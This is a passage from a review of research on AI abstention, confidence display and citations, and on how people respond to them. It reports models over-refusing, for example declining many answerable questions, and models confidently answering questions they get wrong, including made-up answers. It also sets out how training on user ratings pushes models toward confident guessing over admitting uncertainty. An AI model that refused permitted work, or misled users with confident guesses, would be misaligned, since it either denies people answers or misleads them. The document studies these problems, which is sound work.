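The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it correctly said "I don't know" at one of these points. It could often explain the flaw too, but the researchers had asked why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

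They also trained simple classifiers to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using the models' internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers were right over 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore contain information about whether a problem is answerable, although the classifiers may have partly relied on other traces of the editing. The result also doesn't show that the model uses this information when it chooses its answer.

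Liu and colleagues used these signals to build software that monitors the model's activations during reasoning and steers the model towards abstaining when they suggest that the problem is unanswerable.

| Model | Abstained before | Abstained after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
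| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

All five models abstained much more often on the unanswerable problems, and none lost more than 2.5 points of accuracy on the answerable ones. The classifiers were trained on problems from the same collection, so this is a favourable test. Gains on a second collection ranged from about 7 to 30 points. The method requires access to a model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

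### Declining too much or too little

A test can measure guessing separately from knowledge. AA-Omniscience, a factual test by the company Artificial Analysis, gives each model an accuracy score and a hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, so a model that declines whenever it would be wrong scores 0%.

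According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on this test, 57%, when OpenAI released it in April 2026, but its hallucination rate was close to 90%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. Of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got 57 right, got about 38 wrong and declined about five. Its coverage was therefore about 95%, and its selective error, the share of its answers that were wrong, was about 40%. These figures are second-hand and approximate, but they suggest that a leading model of 2026 still answered most of the questions it couldn't get right.

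Other models decline too often. Nahar and colleagues report that on one factual task in the HalluLens benchmark, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate when it answered, but it declined 56.77% of the answerable questions. Some of those abstentions may have been sensible, because a model can get an answerable question wrong. To measure over-abstention, researchers would have to make the model answer the questions it declined and count how many it got right.

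*AbstentionBench* tested the same Llama model, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that models seldom abstained there when they should have answered. The two tests use different questions, so a developer who checks only one could easily try to correct the wrong fault.

Whether a model abstains too much also depends on how much harm an error does. GPT-5-mini gave up 5.8 points of right answers on SimpleQA and avoided 55.9 points of wrong ones, which is worthwhile if an error does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good. In the example with 100 questions, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% gives up 30 right answers to avoid ten wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is plausible for questions about medicine doses but not for most trivia.

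## How do people respond when a system declines to answer?

Even a well-chosen threshold for abstaining can bring little benefit if abstentions drive people away or make them doubt the answers they do get. In experiments, people rate abstentions lower than wrong answers, even though they have some doubts about the wrong answers. There is weaker evidence that abstentions lower people's opinion of the system as a whole.

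### Satisfaction with a wrong answer and with none

In February 2026, Nahar and colleagues had 599 Americans each judge 18 responses from what looked like a live chatbot. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, such as whether lawyers in the US can lie for a client. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct answer to each question and, when instructed to, a believable wrong one. One group saw nine correct and nine wrong answers. For the other groups, abstentions replaced two or four of the 18 answers. Some people were told only that the system could not answer. Others were also told that it had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

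Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. The first two figures in the table are estimates calculated from the paper's averages.

| Response | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| correct answer | about 3.8 |
| wrong answer | about 3.0 |
| abstention, 2 of 18, with a reason | 1.91 |
| abstention, 2 of 18, no reason | 1.23 |
| abstention, 4 of 18, with a reason | 1.41 |
| abstention, 4 of 18, no reason | 1.24 |

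People rated wrong answers 0.82 points less accurate than correct ones, so they did notice some of the errors. But nobody told them which answers were wrong, and they rated the wrong ones about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, near the middle of the scale, so they didn't necessarily prefer an answer they knew to be false.

Giving a reason for abstaining clearly helped when abstentions were rare, but the improvement was small and not significant when they were frequent. Even with rare, explained abstentions, average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.21, compared with 3.38 for the group that saw no abstentions. Two low ratings among 18 are enough to produce that difference, and people were about as satisfied with the remaining answers as before.

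The researchers assigned stock phrases as the reasons, so people were responding to the wording and not to a true account of why the model declined. A real system could offer something more useful, such as part of the answer, a link or a clarifying question. Nahar and colleagues didn't test these, but they cite work by Wester and colleagues in which people found curt denials more frustrating than informative ones.

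After the session, participants rated the whole system on 13 items, including competence, trustworthiness and whether they would use it again, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. On average, participants were neutral on whether they would rather get some answer than none (3.03 out of 5). They seem to have agreed fairly strongly that declining is more ethical than risking false information (4.12), assuming the paper printed that figure before reversing the scale. People can apparently approve of abstention in principle and still dislike it when a system declines to answer their own question.

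The exception was people with a high need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. Those one standard deviation above the average rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, rating correct answers 0.72 points more accurate, compared with 0.93 points for people one standard deviation below the average. A company that adjusted its chatbot to each user's satisfaction might therefore make it guess more often for people who are worse at spotting wrong answers.

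### Abstention as a sign that other answers are better

Nahar and colleagues found that people thought an AI's answers were about equally accurate, and the AI about equally confident in them, whether or not it sometimes abstained. They were testing whether abstaining makes an AI's other answers more believable, as admitting to not knowing may do for a person.

Participants in this experiment were right not to assume that the remaining answers were better, because the researchers rotated the abstentions across questions and half of the remaining answers were wrong in every group. When a system abstains well, the remaining answers are more reliable. In the earlier example with 100 questions, withholding the 20 weakest answers lowers the share of errors among the rest from 26% to 15%. Users might notice that over time if they found out which answers were wrong, but these participants got no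 such feedback. The result shows only that people don't infer from abstentions alone that the other answers are better, so a developer who wants users to know this may have to tell them.

### Later advice

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether an AI's abstentions change how often people follow its later advice. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

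One group got advice from the AI on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of decisions three through six. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommended option on those two.

The researchers chose at random which advice to withhold, and all the advice was correct. A real system would try to withhold its worst advice, so people might accept more of the rest simply because it was better. Here, abstaining didn't improve the advice, so any difference between the groups had to come from how people reacted. The participants didn't know the choice was random. Their instructions presented the abstentions as a deliberate policy of advising only when advice was likely to help.

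| Later advice accepted | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among non-experts wasn't statistically significant on its own, but the difference between experts' and non-experts' reactions was. The two changes almost cancel out across all participants, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that abstentions made no difference.

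"Expert" here means someone who rated their own financial skills highly. The quality of people's choices before they saw advice didn't predict how they reacted to abstentions.

Abstentions seem to have kept experts willing to accept an AI's advice. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at decisions where an expert had first chosen a poor option. Early on, experts accepted advice at similar rates, 57% from an AI that always advised and 61% from one that later began abstaining. After the abstentions began, the rates were 41% and 67%, respectively. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

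Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained did report less mental effort, 2.14 out of 5 compared with 2.64. But in the statistical model, this accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance. Participants reported their effort after making all the decisions, so the study can't show that less effort caused them to accept more advice.

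The comparison group may also have become less receptive because the AI contradicted some experts needlessly. On two of the middle decisions, the AI that always advised recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen well, which may have annoyed them. The researchers found that experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later. That is evidence against this explanation, though 115 experts in two groups is a small sample for ruling it out.

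In an exploratory analysis, abstentions also improved experts' final choices relative to non-experts'. But all the advice was correct, so accepting more of it could hardly do harm. If the AI had been wrong a quarter of the time, the same willingness to follow it would also have led people to accept more wrong advice.

The reaction of non-experts, if it is real, looks small next to the benefit that good abstentions can bring. In the earlier example, a user got 79 of 100 questions right when the AI withheld 18 answers. If the abstentions also made this user reject 5% of the remaining answers at random, and the user got half of those questions right unaided, the total would be about 77.5, still more than the 74 from accepting every answer.

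### Hiding doubtful statements

A system can also abstain from part of an answer without telling the user. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared four ways of handling statements that software had scored by how likely they were to be factual: highlighting the doubtful ones, highlighting the well-supported ones, removing the doubtful ones, or making the doubtful ones vague. In the example of the grant deadline, the vague version might be that applications close this month. The 148 participants each completed four tasks with answers modified in one of these ways or with unmodified answers.

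People trusted the answers more when the system had removed the doubtful statements or made them vague, and thought they were just as good in quality. This may be because a highlight shows people that something could be wrong, whereas an answer with a sentence removed still looks complete.

The factuality scores determine whether the extra trust is deserved. In the earlier grant description, the statement about who may apply had only a 30% chance of being right. Removing it raises the average from 67% to 85%, so readers have good reason to trust the rest a little more. But they may no longer realise that they need to check who can apply, and if the removed statement was true, they have lost a correct answer without knowing it. Highlighting the statement instead would have left it there for them to check.

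People don't always prefer answers with the doubtful parts hidden. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), 208 people took part in two experiments on ways of displaying factuality scores. They preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase according to its score, and found it easier to check an answer's accuracy with this design than with plain text. The design shows which parts are reliable and which are doubtful, while the highlights in *Hide or Highlight* marked only one or the other.

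None of these results tells us whether people accepted more true statements and fewer false ones.

### Training on user ratings

If developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, and people rate a wrong answer above an abstention, the training pushes the model to answer.

The satisfaction ratings from the experiment by Nahar and colleagues show how strong this push could be. An answer with a probability *p* of being right would get an average rating of about

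3.0 + 0.75*p*

Even an answer certain to be wrong gets a rating of 3.0, while the most popular kind of abstention gets 1.91. A model trained only on these ratings would therefore score highest by never abstaining, however unlikely its answers were to be right. To make abstaining the better choice whenever an answer is less than 50% likely to be right, the developer would have to deduct about 2.9 points for each wrong answer, which would first require someone to find out which answers were wrong.

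Nahar and colleagues make the general argument but didn't train a model to test it. Their participants also rated answers to questions they hadn't asked, whereas company raters may have detailed instructions and time to check facts. The size of the effect in practice is therefore uncertain, but its direction fits the earlier evidence that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

Developers could reduce the pressure by changing when and how they ask for ratings. In the experiment with chatbot screenshots by Warren and colleagues, trust fell sharply once people learned that an answer was wrong, so users should rate errors lower if they are asked after they know the outcome. Asking users to rate the whole system might also help, since abstentions had no clear effect on such ratings in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. But a single score for a long series of responses gives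 the model less information about which ones to change.

### When the user should say "I don't know"

A model that always answers can also make its users less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

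In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The last three experiments added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions people declined in the last two experiments.

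| How the AI's advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| on request | no | 32% | 2% |
| on request | yes | 41% | 8% |
| automatically | no | 35% | 1% |
| automatically | yes | 39% | 7% |

Playing for money made people somewhat more careful, but those with AI still declined to answer far less often than those without it. In the experiment with advice on request, people playing for money consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. They also got more questions right, 16% compared with 11%.

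People lost more money when they had AI advice. In the same experiment, people playing for money without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 3 cents over six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong and lost about 36 cents. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. Yet AI advice made people much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake.

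Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had little way of knowing it was. Someone who has mostly had good answers from chatbots might reasonably trust one about the colour of a turtle. The experiments show how badly that trust misleads people when a model answers questions it usually gets wrong. They don't show that people would defer as much to a system they had reason to doubt. The researchers also say they haven't tested the effect with AI advice that is usually right.

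The AI in these experiments was designed to answer rather than decline. If it had said it didn't know the turtle's colour, people might have declined to answer too, or they might have guessed. The first experiment nearly tested this by accident, because the tool failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The researchers treated this as a fault and used prepared answers from then on.

### What people do after an abstention

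When a system declines to answer, users may look the answer up, guess, give up, or ask another chatbot that does answer. If that chatbot is less reliable, even a well-chosen abstention could leave them worse off.

The experiments on satisfaction and trust didn't record what people decided after a system declined to answer. Wolczynski and colleagues did record decisions, but they measured how random abstentions affected decisions where the AI gave advice. Nahar and colleagues cite a more relevant study by Kaate and colleagues, in which AI-generated personas made up answers to 52% of the questions that had no answer. People were more likely to get a question wrong when a persona made up an answer, and they accepted the made-up answer more than half the time. Abstaining would probably have prevented some of those errors, but when a question does have an answer, people also need a way to find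 it.

Measuring the benefit would require an experiment with two versions of the same AI, one that answers everything and one that abstains when it is likely to be wrong. Participants could use other sources, and the researchers would score their final answers to all the questions, including those the AI declined. In the example with 100 questions, the second version withholds 18 answers, four of which would have been correct. Its users score higher only if they get more than four of those 18 questions (about 22%) right some other way. None of these experiments measured that share.

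## What happens when the mechanisms are used together?

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, such as a confidence label or a set of links. Real products combine several mechanisms. A chatbot may link to sources, explain its answer, hedge part of it and decline to answer the rest of the question, and each of these affects how useful the others are.

### How one mechanism changes another

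The AI in the earlier example gets 74 of 100 questions right and marks 20 of its answers "30% confident". Only six of those 20 are right. Suppose the user has time to check or replace 20 answers. Without links, they can only replace an answer with their own guess, which is right half the time. With links, they can check an answer and end up with the right one 90% of the time.

| What the user sees | What the user does | Total right |
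|---|---|---|
| answers only | accepts everything | 74 |
| confidence | replaces the 20 weakest answers with guesses | 78 |
| links | checks 20 answers at random | 77 |
| confidence and links | checks the 20 weakest answers | 86 |

Showing a confidence figure alone adds four right answers and showing links alone adds about three, but showing both adds 12. The confidence figure helps users see which answers to check, and the links let them check those answers instead of guessing.

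An explanation can undo part of this gain. If fluent explanations persuade the user to keep half of the 20 weak answers without checking them, the total falls from 86 to 80. Something similar may have happened in the experiment with the invented AI system Theta. Sources made people accept fewer wrong answers, but adding an explanation largely cancelled that effect.

Abstention and confidence displays rely on the same score, so neither works if that score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Abstention also makes the score less useful for telling the remaining answers apart. If the AI withholds the 20 lowest-scoring answers out of 100, AUROC falls from 0.81 for the full set to 0.70 for the other 80. A user who is right half the time unaided then has no reason to replace any of the remaining answers with a guess. The confidence figures still help a user who can check answers, because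 the 40 answers at 75% contain ten of the 12 remaining errors.

### Trust that follows confidence

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, showed that a good confidence score can change people's behaviour without improving their decisions. Their AI, a conventional classifier rather than a language model, predicted whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The 72 participants each made their own prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

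When participants couldn't see the AI's confidence, they chose its prediction about equally often whether that confidence was high or low. Seeing it led them to choose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, but didn't make their final predictions more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%, and the participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. Their own predictions were usually no better than the AI's when it was unsure, and they mostly agreed with it already when it was confident.

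In a second experiment, nine people saw a chart of Shapley values, which showed how much age, occupation and other details had contributed to each prediction. The chart didn't make their choices follow the AI's confidence or improve accuracy, but nine people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Zhang and colleagues never showed the chart and the confidence figure together, so we can't tell from these experiments whether one strengthens or weakens the other.

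*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of changing a language model's advice. The 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some saw the advice unchanged. Others saw it with a warning to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or rewritten to guide them towards an answer without stating one.

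These changes reduced overreliance but also tended to make people reject good advice. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. The highlights had the least effect on reliance, and people rated the advice less favourably when it had highlights. Guidance without an answer made people better at sticking with their own judgement when the advice was wrong, but it took them much longer to work through. No participant saw two of the changes at once, so it is unknown whether, for example, a warning makes people pay more attention to highlights.

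### Where to look in a long answer

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence score with explanations and suggested next steps. The software marks doubtful parts of a long answer and ranks them by how likely they are to be wrong. When the user selects one, a card explains what the problem might be (for example, the model may have confused two places) and suggests a way to check it.

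Eighteen people each used U-Lens on one AI-written text and a simpler interface on another. The simpler interface used the same scoring method but only labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants could check five statements in each text before handing it to an imaginary teammate.

| Measure | Labels only | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
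| checks spent on correct statements, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| checked statements judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| quality of the handover note (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in correct judgements. Almost every statement that people checked with U-Lens contained an error, but they still misjudged more than a quarter of the statements they checked. Finding doubtful statements was evidently easier than judging whether they were true. Some data may be missing, because an average of 1.75 wasted checks is possible with 16 people but not with 18.

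Participants followed the suggested way of checking in 43 of 90 cases, so they didn't follow the suggestions automatically. Their main worry was the text that U-Lens left unmarked. One said that if an error was in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Mei and colleagues scored the five checks and the notes but didn't count the errors left in the text, so their results can't show how often errors in unmarked sentences went unchecked. U-Lens also differed from the simpler interface in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the ranking from that of the explanations or the suggestions.

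### AVA: citing pages and declining

AVA (AI + Verified Analysis) answers questions about policy and development from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, describe how its citation check also decides whether it answers:

1. Software splits the question into smaller ones and searches the reports for relevant passages.
2. A model drafts an answer and links its factual claims to pages in the reports.
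3. Another model compares the claims with the passages. It calculates coverage, the share of claims with direct support, and agreement, which measures how consistent the sources are.
4. If either score is too low or the evidence is too thin, AVA declines, explains what is missing and suggests other ways to ask.

AVA therefore abstains based on whether the library supports an answer, not on whether the answer is likely to be false. It may decline a question that any economist could answer, and it may answer from an outdated report. How often it declines depends heavily on the size of the library. With about 50 reports, AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions. After the library grew to over 4,000 reports in July 2025, it declined fewer than 10%, with the same threshold for evidence.

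The checking model can also make mistakes, and when it passes an unsupported answer, the user sees that answer with citations. One user described rephrasing questions until AVA answered. If the checker wrongly passed 10% of unsupported answers and each rephrasing were an independent attempt, five attempts would produce at least one unsupported answer 41% of the time.

Karnatak and colleagues tested AVA between May and August 2025 with people working in policy, development and related fields. They randomly assigned 2,212 people to get immediate access and 552 to a waiting list. Only 243 people with access (11%) and 121 on the waiting list (22%) completed the final survey. The two groups reported no significant difference in how much working time AI tools saved them. This may be because the waiting group had other tools, since 80% of them had used another AI service in the past week, compared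 with 24% of AVA's users.

The paper's abstract links regular use of AVA to 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved per week, based on a comparison of people who returned to AVA with people who used it in only one session. By the lower estimates, both groups reported smaller time savings from AI than before the trial, down about 0.9 hours for returning users and 2.8 hours for the others. The difference between these declines, 1.8 hours, wasn't significant at the usual 5% level. The 2.4-hour figure seems to also include a half-hour gap between the groups that existed before the trial. People who found AI more useful may also have been more likely to return.

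The researchers also interviewed 20 users, whose feedback was much more positive than the results of the time-savings comparison. Seventeen gave the citations the top rating for usefulness. They mostly checked claims that were surprising or contained numbers, and none reported a citation that didn't match its claim. Many also liked that AVA sometimes declined to answer. One said that "I don't know" was "half of the answer" they were looking for, since it could point to a gap in the research.

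Others found abstentions frustrating. One said they would just use Google if AVA kept declining to answer, and another thought "I don't know" sounded rude. Several wanted AVA to help them narrow the question or send them to another tool.

Interviews can't show whether AVA's answers were right or whether users caught the wrong ones. Nobody reported a false citation, but users opened only some of the citations. One interviewee concluded that AVA "does not fabricate", a belief that could lead someone to stop checking. In the final survey, 82% of 118 users called AVA's summaries accurate and trustworthy, but the researchers didn't compare these opinions with answers marked for accuracy. Many interviewees also trusted AVA because they already trusted the World Bank, where most of the researchers worked. To separate the effects of citations, abstention and reputation, the researchers would have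 needed to test versions of AVA without one or more of them.

### Two AI advisers in a quiz

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players working with 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw an answer, a confidence figure and an explanation from each of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. The question writers had tried to include questions that people and AI would find hard for different reasons, which gave each side more chances to help the other.

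Confidence was a poor guide. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The systems produced their confidence figures in different ways, so the one with the higher figure wasn't necessarily more likely to be right. A researcher watched recordings of the games and noted what teams based their decisions on. Decisions based on confidence were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for decisions based on the players' own knowledge. But the 52.3% is imprecise, because teams relied on confidence in only 2.2% of decisions, which would be about 30 of the 1,440 in the study.

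Teams dropped wrong answers 12% more often when explanations referred to specific clues in the question. This fits the earlier evidence that explanations help when they are easy to check, because players can compare a clue with the question. However, the researchers didn't assign explanations at random. An AI system may be more likely to cite the right clue when its answer is correct, so the correctness of the answer could account for some of the difference.

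Players also responded to features that were less predictive of correctness. For instance, quotation marks in an explanation were among the best predictors of whether a team would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer were a language model's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was.

The second AI system could make a team's answers worse. When a team was wrong and one system gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The team may have treated the agreement as confirmation.

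### Average effects on human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Neither showing the AI's confidence nor adding an explanation made a significant difference to these results.

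Vaccaro and colleagues go further than their evidence when they suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to confidence and explanations. An average effect near zero can result from benefits in some tasks and harm in others, and the experiments with explanations differed from those without them in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of an explanation depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

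Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments with the same interface, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. This would also help explain why confidence figures didn't improve the income predictions, where people had little knowledge to add.

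In a later preprint that covers generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) had AI agents find and read the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was similar. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

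This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone. People may just have followed a more accurate AI more often, so this doesn't show that explanations helped them spot errors. A gain over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, would be stronger evidence of good judgement, but the paper reports no similar advantage there. The analysis was also exploratory, with no correction for testing many features. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They don't discuss the effect of showing confidence.

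### Handing over work without reading it

An AI agent that edits code or books a trip may take many steps that nobody reads. Two of the experiments above included a simple version of this situation. In half of the conditions in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, people decided whether to hand a prediction to the AI without seeing what it would predict. The confidence figure had the same effect in these conditions, with people handing over more predictions when the figure was high.

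In another part of the quiz, AI systems could answer for their team without asking, unless the team muted them for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI systems on. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than was best in hindsight, when the AI might already have lost points for the team. Gor and colleagues also found that teams muted an AI system less when it had recently answered well, so they were judging it by its record, and it takes time and mistakes for a bad record to build up.

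Neither experiment included an agent that could stop partway through a task and ask for help. A confidence threshold for each step wouldn't be enough for deciding when to ask. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of ten steps right, it would stay above a 90% threshold throughout. But if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, it would complete the whole task correctly only about 60% of the time. The agent would need to estimate the chance that everything so far is right, and ask before a step that would be hard to undo. The person would then need to see what it had done and which sources it had used, because a confidence score alone wouldn't show which step to check.
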